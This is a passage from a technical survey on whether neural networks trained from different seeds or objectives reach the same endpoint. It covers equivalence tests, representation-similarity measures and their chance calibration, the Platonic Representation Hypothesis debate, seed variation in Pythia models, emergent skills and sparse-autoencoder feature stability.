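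Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that there is an important difference unless the data contradict it. Before the experiment, the researchers fix a margin, the smallest difference they would consider important. They then check whether the data rule out a difference at least that large in either direction. With the usual 5 per cent error rate, the data do so if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

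Suppose the margin is 0.05. In the first invented case, the difference between the objectives is 0.01 and its interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.017. The whole interval is within the margin, so the objectives are equivalent. The difference would also be significant in an ordinary test on the same data, with a p-value of about 0.02, because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. The researchers should also run the equivalence test within each architecture, so that opposite effects in different architectures can't cancel out.

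Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, work out how many runs such a test needs. For an 80 per cent chance of success when the true difference is zero, their formula comes to roughly

runs per group ≥ 17.1 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ margin)²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of runs needed. Knopov and Shvai applied the formula to an earlier comparison of two training methods, with two runs each. The methods' scores for detecting unfamiliar images differed by less than 0.006. The margin was 0.01 and the standard deviation about 0.008, so the formula gives 11 runs per method, or 12 after a correction for small samples. With only two runs per method, the test had about a 3 per cent chance of certifying equivalence, so its failure to certify it was very little evidence about the methods. The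 estimate of 12 is very uncertain because the standard deviation came from just four runs. Its 95 per cent interval is 4 to 3,542 runs per method. Knopov and Shvai recommend never using fewer than five.

The result depends on the margin, so researchers have to justify the margin independently of the data they are about to test. In the comparison of training methods, a gain of less than 0.01 would not have been worth the extra work of the more complicated method. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin at 0.03 by doubling an empirically estimated tolerance of 0.015. A study of endpoints can set its margin relative to the effect of the change that is known to matter. If cutting out the animals lowers the score by 0.5, a margin of 0.05 is a tenth of that effect.

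Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, used an equivalence test to claim convergence. They trained small language models that send each piece of text to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and compared five designs for choosing the experts, with three seeds each. With a margin of 0.03 in the loss, all ten pairs of designs were equivalent, although six pairs also showed small, detectable differences. A standard design with about five times as many weights for choosing experts had a loss 0.033 below the best of the five, which is outside the margin, so the measurement could detect a change that mattered. But the largest difference between the five was 0.023, so not every pair would have passed with a margin of 0.02.

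Ternovtsii and Bilak computed their confidence intervals by resampling batches of test text, which leaves out the variation between seeds. This omission can be serious. In one of Knopov and Shvai's simulations with large differences between seeds, 95 per cent intervals that resampled only the test items contained the true difference about 53 per cent of the time, however many runs there were. Ternovtsii and Bilak also publish results for individual runs, which allow a rough check with runs as the unit. The 90 per cent interval for the difference in loss between the design that uses twelve experts at once and the one that uses four at a time in three rounds runs from just above zero to 0.025. This fits inside a margin of 0.03, so their conclusion holds for this pair, but only at the wider margin. All the models learned to predict text, so the study supports the claim that the endpoint doesn't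 depend on how experts are chosen, but it doesn't test the effect of the objective.

With enough runs, an equivalence test on averages would pass in the third invented case as well. The standard deviation in a large sample is about 0.45, for which the formula gives roughly 1,400 runs per objective. With that many runs, the test would probably show that both objectives lead to an average of 0.5, even though no run ends there.

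### What a few seeds can prove

Suppose 20 runs all end within the margin. If a proportion p of all possible seeds ended outside it, the probability of seeing no exception in 20 runs would be (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 14 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as one in seven.

| Runs without an exception | Highest exception rate still possible at 95 per cent confidence |
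|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The usual three seeds can miss a second endpoint. If each of two endpoints attracts half the seeds, three runs will all reach the same endpoint in a quarter of experiments, and six runs in about 3 per cent. A single run per cell is worse, because two objectives would appear to lead to different endpoints half the time even if the objective had no effect.

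Large experiments can save runs by repeating only some conditions. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 image classifier designs once each and retrained two of them to estimate the effect of chance. The middle half of the designs had errors between 11.5 and 15.5 per cent, and retraining either of the two designs changed the error far less than switching designs did. This is enough to compare how much architecture and seed affect the error overall, but it can't rule out that some of the other 498 designs could reach either of two endpoints depending on the seed.

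The number of objectives also limits the conclusion. An experiment that trains networks from a thousand seeds under two objectives still compares only two objectives. If researchers drew 20 objectives at random from a large collection and all 20 led to the same endpoint, up to 14 per cent of the collection could still lead elsewhere. In practice, researchers don't draw objectives at random, and they tend to pick similar ones, like the eight in the study of fake speech.

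### Replaying evolution

Biologists use the same kind of design to separate adaptation, chance and history. They let several populations evolve from each of several ancestors under the same selection. Differences between populations with the same ancestor measure chance, and any additional differences between populations with different ancestors measure history. Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, did this with proteins that help control cell death. They started from six proteins, including four reconstructions of ancient ones, and selected each for a change in the molecules it binds, with four replicates per protein. All 24 replicates acquired the selected binding, but mostly through different mutations. Two replicates from the same protein differed in 78 per cent of the changes they acquired, compared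 with 92 per cent for two replicates from different proteins under the same selection. Chance raised the genetic variance by 30 per cent on average and history by a further 80 per cent, which together made it 2.4 times as large.

The proteins converged in function but not in sequence, and in other experiments convergence also depended on the property measured. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013) moved plant viruses with six different histories to a common host. The effects of history on infection largely disappeared, but 68 of 94 earlier mutations remained. In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in bacteria. The bacteria's growth still depended on their history, but which genes mutated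 in the new environment did not. To match a full crossed design, biologists also have to vary the environment, which corresponds to the objective because it determines which traits selection favors. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022) evolved three populations for each combination of four bacterial strains, four versions of each strain and four food sources, for a total of 192.

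The analogy with training has limits. Selection acts on random mutations in a population, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction of change for a single network. An ancestral protein also has a long history, unlike a random seed, so changing the ancestor is less like changing the seed than like starting from a network that has already learned another task. Chance and history multiplied each other's effects in the proteins, but in the image networks of *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, varying both the initial weights and the order of the examples produced no more variation than varying either alone. Training can also be replayed exactly, which biologists can't do with evolution. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated a run with the same seed, the final weights matched bit for bit. Researchers can therefore repeat a run up to any step, change one thing,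 and attribute every later difference to that change.

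## How can we tell whether two networks have ended in the same place?

The crossed design requires a score for how similar two trained networks are, and different scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair. Every score ignores some differences by design, so we have to know which ones before we can interpret the result.

### Comparing weights

Because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, a comparison of weights has to match up the units first. Let aᵢ be the list of all incoming and outgoing weights of unit i in network A, and bᵢ the same list for its partner in network B. The matched distance is

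distance² = sum over all units of ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

using whichever pairing makes the sum smallest. With one hidden layer, a standard algorithm finds the best pairing quickly. In deeper networks, the order chosen for one layer affects the match in the next, and researchers usually settle for an approximate solution.

Matching corrects only for differences in the order of the units. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists other changes that leave a ReLU network's output unchanged. You can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, split a unit into two copies that each carry half the outgoing weight, or add a unit with no outgoing weight. The matched distance counts all of these as differences. A small distance is therefore good evidence that two networks compute nearly the same function, but a large distance is very little evidence that they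 compute different ones.

### Comparing representations

To compute linear CKA, researchers give both networks the same n inputs and record one layer of each. Let X be a table of the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting every column's average. Let Y be the same for the second network. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula is easier to understand in terms of pairs of inputs. Multiplying the activations for two inputs unit by unit and adding up the products shows how similar the network makes them. Doing this for every pair gives an n-by-n table for each network, and CKA is 1 when one network's table is a multiple of the other's.

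CKA ignores rotations of the activations and their overall scale, but not uneven stretching. Suppose a layer in one network has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a layer in another has the same two features with one of them ten times as large. Both layers contain the same information, yet their CKA is only 0.71. CKA also gives most weight to the features that vary most. Two networks that share one feature of variance 100 score 0.999 even if each has nine other features of variance 1 that are unrelated to the other network's.

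Those two networks would agree on only a small share of nearest neighbours, because the nine unrelated features largely decide which inputs end up closest together. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures this directly. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the k inputs that network A places closest to it, and N_B(i) the k that network B places closest. Then

overlap = average over all inputs of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

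Researchers often use k = 10. The overlap ignores how far away the neighbours are and how the remaining inputs are arranged. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that if one network stretches all distances by a rule that preserves their order, the overlap stays at 1, while CKA can fall close to zero.

The overlap also depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. When Shi and colleagues compared vision models with language models at k = 10, the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The level expected by chance fell even faster, so the overlap went from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. Adding images brings each input's ten nearest neighbours closer, which makes the test finer. Overlaps from test sets of different sizes are therefore comparable only if k grows in proportion to the number of inputs. (For recurrent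 networks, which process a sequence step by step, researchers can also compare how the activations change over time.)

### Comparing outputs

If both networks assign probabilities to the same list of answers, we can compare the probabilities with a divergence. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over inputs:

D(p, q) = sum over answers y of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))

If one network gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.31, although both networks choose the first answer. If one network gives 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is only 0.0008, but the networks choose different answers. The divergence also depends on the order of the networks, and swapping them in the first example gives 0.23. Language models that cut text into different pieces have no common list of next pieces,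 so the comparison has to use something they share, such as the options in a multiple-choice question.

The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the networks choose different answers. It ignores how confident the networks are, and we can only judge it against their accuracy, as with Mutlu's digit networks. If two yes-or-no classifiers are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 18 per cent of inputs. Neither output measure captures what happens inside the networks, and the results of both apply only to the kind of input tested.

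### The same function with different representations

Two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still have a CKA near zero. For example, suppose a hidden layer has one useful feature with variance 1, and a second unit is added that responds to something unrelated, with variance 9 and no outgoing weight. The output doesn't change, but the CKA between the old layer and the new one is 0.11.

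Braun and colleagues derived every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible loss in a two-layer linear network, where the output is W₂W₁x. They found that the hidden layer can arrange the inputs almost arbitrarily as long as it keeps the information the task requires. Conversely, two networks can have exactly the same hidden layer and compute different functions, because their second layers can read out different things. In the animal-and-background experiment, for example, one hidden layer could serve both objectives.

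Nonlinear networks can also have different activations and still make the same predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for each training image did not change.

Some further requirements do fix the representation. If random errors disturb the weights of the linear network, the expected loss rises with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared outgoing weights. Minimising this sum favours balanced weights in the earlier model with two weights. All the solutions that minimise it share the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. The solutions with the smallest weights also share a pattern, though usually a different one. Requiring robustness to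 noisy inputs or good performance on new data does not fix the representation.

Braun and colleagues describe the available solutions but not which of them training finds. Shi and colleagues examined that question in linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. After gradient descent without any penalty, none of 48 pairs of runs had a CKA of at least 0.99, whatever the size of the training set. With weight decay, pairs reliably did once the training set had at least 4,096 examples. The task was the same throughout, so the difference in convergence came from the learning rule.

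Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. A single score for the whole network would hide this difference, so researchers should state which layers they compared when they make claims about representations.

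### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim that networks converge across objectives is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture by Huh and colleagues. It holds that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data (such as images and text), become more alike as they grow larger and more capable, and that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

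Huh and colleagues draw their main evidence from comparing vision models with language models. A vision model processes a set of photographs, and a language model processes the captions. The test is whether photographs that the vision model places close together have captions that the language model also places close together. This nearest-neighbour overlap was higher for more capable language models. However, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026), they saw only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

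The models had very different objectives. The language models learned to predict text, while the vision models learned to classify photographs, fill in hidden parts of them, or match them with captions. But the training data also differed, and the models that learned from captions had already been trained on language. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about objectives than an experiment that changes only the objective.

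### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways in which larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is width. If we shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activations for one photograph are paired with the other network's activations for a random caption, any real correspondence disappears. The average CKA is then

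chance CKA = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)

where PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions in which a layer's activations vary. For d independent features of equal variance, it is about nd/(n + d), so the chance CKA is about d/(n + d). Chance neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), because each network picks k of the other n − 1 inputs, and width plays no part.

| Width d | Chance CKA, n = 1,000 | Chance CKA, n = 10,000 | Chance overlap for k = 10, n = 1,000 |
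|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary in fewer effective directions than they have units, so their chance levels are lower than these, but the effect can still invalidate a comparison. In a crossed design with 1,000 inputs, unrelated networks of width 1,000 could look far more alike than unrelated networks of width 100, and we would wrongly attribute the difference to convergence within the wider architecture.

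The number of inputs matters as much as the width. Usama and Chang found a higher CKA on the 201 problems that most models failed (0.897) than on the 224 that most solved (0.830). CKA was 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved, but even unrelated wide layers can score close to 1 with so few inputs. The difference between hard and easy problems is more credible, because neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard ones (0.645 against 0.584), and chance overlap was only about 0.02 in both groups.

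Depth is the other source of inflation. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 give 384 pairs. With more pairs, the highest score tends to be higher by chance. For independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a thousand is 3.2 above. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect in practice but doesn't remove it.

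Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same order in all its layers, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times (200 in their simulations) shows what scores arise by chance. They take a threshold τ that chance exceeds at most 5 per cent of the time and compute

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

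or zero if the score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.09, but only 0.2 if it is 0.5.

### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the Platonic test on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A comparison of video models with language models gave the same pattern.

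The models increasingly matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. A version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods rather than a common global geometry.

Even this weaker claim describes only a trend. When Shi and colleagues tested vision and language models on 256 images, the median pair of one vision model and one language model shared fewer than one in ten nearest neighbours. The two kinds of model may be moving toward each other, but they are still far from a common endpoint on this measure.

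### Disputes over the calibrated result

Shi and colleagues argue that the trend in CKA may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.6 and would score 0.2 by chance, while another scores 0.55 and would score 0.5 by chance. The highest raw score is 0.6, from the first pair, but the highest score after shuffling is about 0.5, from the second. Calibrating the highest raw score against the highest shuffled score gives 0.2, whereas calibrating the first pair against its own chance score gives 0.5. If larger models have more layers with high chance scores, calibrating the maximum can hide a real increase.

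They tested this in four families of language models by measuring how consistently CKA with the vision models rose as the language models got larger. This trend is 1 if CKA rose at every step up in size and −1 if it fell at every step.

| Language models | Trend in the highest CKA, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
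| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA rose faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

However, their own results give reasons for caution. They had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if each pair of layers was calibrated before taking the maximum, but it reversed. Two of the families contain only three model sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. Huh and colleagues had also clipped extreme values before scaling each activation pattern to the same length. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend in neighbour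 overlap, which survived calibration, can depend on how the activations are prepared.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions the contrast between local and global agreement. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA also depends on distances, so the two measures differ in more than scale. The paper therefore compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. The share of links common to both models rose with the models' ability, even after calibration. When the links also had to match in length, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, for both neighbours and trees. The paper argues that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

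The evidence for global convergence from spanning trees mostly concerns nearest neighbours, though. A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of those that vision and language models shared. The remaining shared links were more common than chance would predict in nearly all pairs of models, but did not clearly become more common as model size increased.

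Bangachev and colleagues offer a reason why two networks might give an input the same neighbours but different distances to them. In their model, every input has a few attributes out of a large set, and a network represents the input by adding up one direction for each attribute. Inputs that share many attributes end up close together in any good network, but the distances differ because each network gives the attributes different weights. Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that width raises CKA only by chance. A wider network has room for attribute directions that interfere less with each other, which would make its representations more like those of other good networks. Across 30 models, they found less interference at greater widths. This could be a real benefit of width, but calibration is still needed. Shuffling destroys any similarity due to shared attributes, and the chance scores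 that Shi and colleagues measured after shuffling still rose with model size.

### Shared architecture and shared data

Shuffling tests whether two networks' responses to the same input are related. If the score is well above the shuffled level, both networks are responding to something in the inputs, but they may not have learned to do so. For example, two untrained image networks will probably each give similar activations to two dark photographs, because the photographs have similar pixel values. Shuffling the photographs removes this match between the networks along with any learned one, so the test counts both as real agreement.

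Usama and Chang measured how large this effect can be by comparing their 14 language models with untrained versions that had random weights. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher in the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. These CKA scores are uncalibrated, but chance can't explain the neighbour result, since the overlap expected by chance with five neighbours and 800 problems is about 0.006.

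Usama and Chang conclude that the models' shared architecture makes them similar from the start, and that training drives them apart. The problems, which came from four test sets, may also have contributed to the similarity. If the wording or format differs between test sets, a network can separate the sets by those differences alone. The averages don't show whether trained models are alike in the same way as untrained ones. If a direct comparison showed that trained models resembled each other no more than they resembled untrained models, their similarity would probably be left over from the architecture.

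This result is harder to apply to the comparison between images and captions. An untrained vision model receives pixels and an untrained language model receives words, so architecture alone gives them much less in common, and it wouldn't obviously make their similarity vary with ability. Shared data is a more serious alternative explanation here, because people wrote the captions to describe the photographs, and both kinds of model have training sets that cover many of the same things. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models (which turn a text into a list of numbers) agree more on common words than on rare ones, as we would expect if similarity depends on how much training data the models had for each word.

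Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to inferring a shared picture of reality from similar representations. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a system enters the same internal state when it sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light, the correlation alone doesn't determine what the state represents. The same problem affects any similarity score computed on familiar inputs. In the earlier example of cows on grass, neighbour overlap could be equally high whether both networks detected cows or both detected grass, unless the test also included cows elsewhere and empty meadows.

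## What happens when only the random seed changes?

Repeating a training run with only the seed changed shows how much chance contributes to the endpoint. For language models, much of the evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which describes 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the same collection of English documents, training on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the software shuffled the documents and packed them into training sequences, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

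### Four phases of agreement

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how alike these models' predictions were at different points in training. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and a sample of held-out text containing 4,662 tokens. At each position in the text, they compared the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from the previous section. Their score is

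convergence = −(average of D over positions and pairs of seeds)

The score is zero if all the models give identical probabilities, and becomes more negative the more they differ. It went through four phases, at roughly the same steps for every model size.

| Phase | Training steps | Tokens read by the end | Change in agreement | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | 34 million | Almost none | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
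| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 540 million | Rises quickly | How common each token is, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 4 billion | Falls quickly | Context begins to matter, differently in each run |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to 128,000, the last step examined | 270 billion | Rises slowly in larger models | Context matters more, and predictions settle |

The first three phases take up less than 2 per cent of training. The agreement in the first two is also easy to explain. In the first, the models have not yet learned anything, and in the second they have learned token frequencies, which are the same in any large sample of the text.

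During the third phase, the models became less alike while each got better at predicting the text. This is possible because models can all give the correct token a higher probability while dividing the rest differently among the wrong ones. Suppose there are only three possible tokens and the third is correct. Two models that have learned only the tokens' frequencies might both give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each model's loss is then −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and D is zero. Later, one model gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, while the other gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both losses have fallen to 0.69, but D has risen to 0.42. A falling loss therefore doesn't imply that runs are approaching a common endpoint.

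After step 2,000, larger models reconverged faster than smaller ones. The smallest hardly reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. The turning point coincided with the formation of induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training. But van der Wal and colleagues report that the learning rate also stops rising at about this point, then declines for the rest of the run. The smaller updates could slow the divergence even if induction heads had no effect. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the rising learning rate may have affected the early phases. Training a few models with a longer or shorter rise would help to separate the two explanations.

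Even for a single model size, convergence across seeds also varies widely between tokens, which the average doesn't show. Frequent tokens kept most of their early agreement through the third phase, whereas agreement on rare tokens fell sharply and ended lower than before training. Function words such as "the" and "of" converged more than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In a list of sample tokens, D ranged from 0.013 to 2.87.

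The pattern was broadly the same when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A set of BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, also diverged and then slowly reconverged, although their saved checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases.

### Similar scores with different answers

The accuracy of the PolyPythias models on multiple-choice tests varied little between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two of the 50 runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million weights, and in both the loss had spiked during training. One of them, seed 3, is among the five runs that Fehlauer and colleagues used at that size, and it appears in four of their ten pairs. Their largest models may therefore look less alike than ordinary runs would.

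The models' individual answers agreed much less than their accuracies. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If the four options were equally popular, this means that two models chose the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models' probabilities were already moving apart. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this was because the models all began by choosing the same wrong answers.

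They also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. The classifiers did about equally well whatever the seed. As with Mutlu's digit networks, the information available converged, but the activations may still encode it in different ways.

Differences between replicate models can be much larger on unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen reported that copies of BERT with similar test scores generalised very differently after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem underspecification. The example of cows on grass illustrates the same problem. More recent work has used many more seeds to show how models' performance on unfamiliar inputs can be distributed.

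### Outcomes with two peaks

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so that "The dog that can't bark can swim" becomes "Can the dog that can't bark swim?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Can't the dog that bark can swim?" Every question in the training data fit both rules. The test used sentences on which the rules differ, so a model that always follows the correct rule scores 100 per cent and one that always follows the simpler rule scores 0.

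They trained each design on each mixture of data with 80 different seeds. Most models with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0. Models with three layers clustered around 70 per cent because they didn't apply either rule consistently. Greater size therefore made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models. This resembles the third invented case in the crossed design, where the average describes almost none of the runs.

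In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed. The smallest models all failed, but as soon as models had enough layers or enough attention heads, a separate group of highly successful runs appeared. The share of successful runs then grew gradually as size increased further.

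This can make progress look more sudden than it is. If the chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the most common result changes from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model at each size will often see this change and conclude that the larger model has crossed a threshold. The addition experiment did have a real threshold, but it was at a smaller size, where success first became possible.

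Pass-or-fail scoring can also produce two peaks even when ability varies smoothly across models. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The addition results still had two peaks.

The researchers couldn't afford to train hundreds of large models from scratch, so they took an existing model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then trained all the weights further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, using 80 different sets of random replacements for each mixture.

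| Share of multiple-choice questions in the training data | Accuracy across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0 |
| 10% | One group near 0, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

Random guessing gives 25 per cent on this test, so the lower group had failed to answer in the right format. A larger version with 1.5 billion weights had no failures at a share of 10 per cent. The two peaks therefore mostly reflect differences in answer format rather than knowledge. The runs shared most of their initial weights, so they may understate the variation between fully independent models.

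Across these seeds, the distribution of loss on the training text had a single, smooth peak, even though the distribution of accuracy had two. Someone monitoring only the training loss would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

### How attention patterns produce the jumps

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it acquires a skill. They used all ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes and tested each skill with a single prompt, such as a repeated string of numbers with the last number missing. They counted a model as having the skill if its most likely next token was correct, then searched the saved checkpoints for the first that had it.

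Some of the smaller models never learned to complete the repeated string. All ten seeds learned to do so at both 160 million and 410 million weights, although ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The training step at which the skill appeared varied widely between seeds, but was earlier on average in larger models.

An attention head is a part of the model that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For each head, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention pattern from the first checkpoint with the skill and inserted it into the previous checkpoint, leaving the weights unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this swap raised the probability of the correct answer. Inserting the top 16 heads' patterns together recovered most of the improvement. For the repeated string, one of these heads attended to the previous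 token and another to the token the model had to copy.

This is good evidence that the attention patterns caused the jump in those runs, although the checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart. The experiment moved patterns only between checkpoints of the same run, so it doesn't show whether different seeds solve the task with equivalent heads. The study reports overlap between heads only for different prompts given to the same model.

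Artificial tasks showed more clearly why the timing varies. In one, the model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each depending on three of the original bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model found the right three bits for another output. Runs with different seeds found them in different orders and at different times. When each output depended on eight bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the correct bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps, so most of the training time had gone into finding those bits.

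A run without a skill may therefore just need more time. If a skill is equally likely to appear at every step and takes one full training run to appear on average, about 37 per cent of seeds will still lack it when training stops. If a larger model learns it twice as fast, this falls to 14 per cent, and if four times as fast, to 2 per cent. The results across seeds would have two peaks at any given moment, but all the runs would reach the same endpoint if training went on long enough. In the Pythia models, skills didn't disappear once they had appeared, which fits this account.

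In the question-forming models, by contrast, both rules fit all the training questions, so the loss on those questions doesn't favour either rule, although batch noise or weight decay might. Researchers can distinguish slow learning from separate endpoints by training the failed runs for longer, or by adding the missing attention pattern and checking whether it persists.

### Do the same features recur?

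Interpretability researchers try to break a network's activations into meaningful parts, called features. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations by adding up a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, which might respond to French text or the names of cities. If the features are the network's real building blocks, we would expect the autoencoder to find the same ones each time we train it.

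Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing only an autoencoder's random seed often changes the features it learns. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30 per cent of the features recurred when they changed the seed. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the autoencoders.

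In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined this instability by training 96 autoencoders on the same layer of one copy of GPT-2, an older language model. The autoencoders differed only in their initial weights. Two features counted as the same if the angle between their directions was at most about 46 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.7). About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. With ten times the usual amount of training, about 8 per cent still almost never reappeared.

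Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the rebuilt activations far less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. Many of these responded to word fragments or punctuation.

As a group, however, the unstable features of one autoencoder lay in nearly the same region of activation space as those of another, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also found the plane, but described it with different directions each time. Counting matching features therefore makes these autoencoders look partly unstable, even though their features span largely the same regions.

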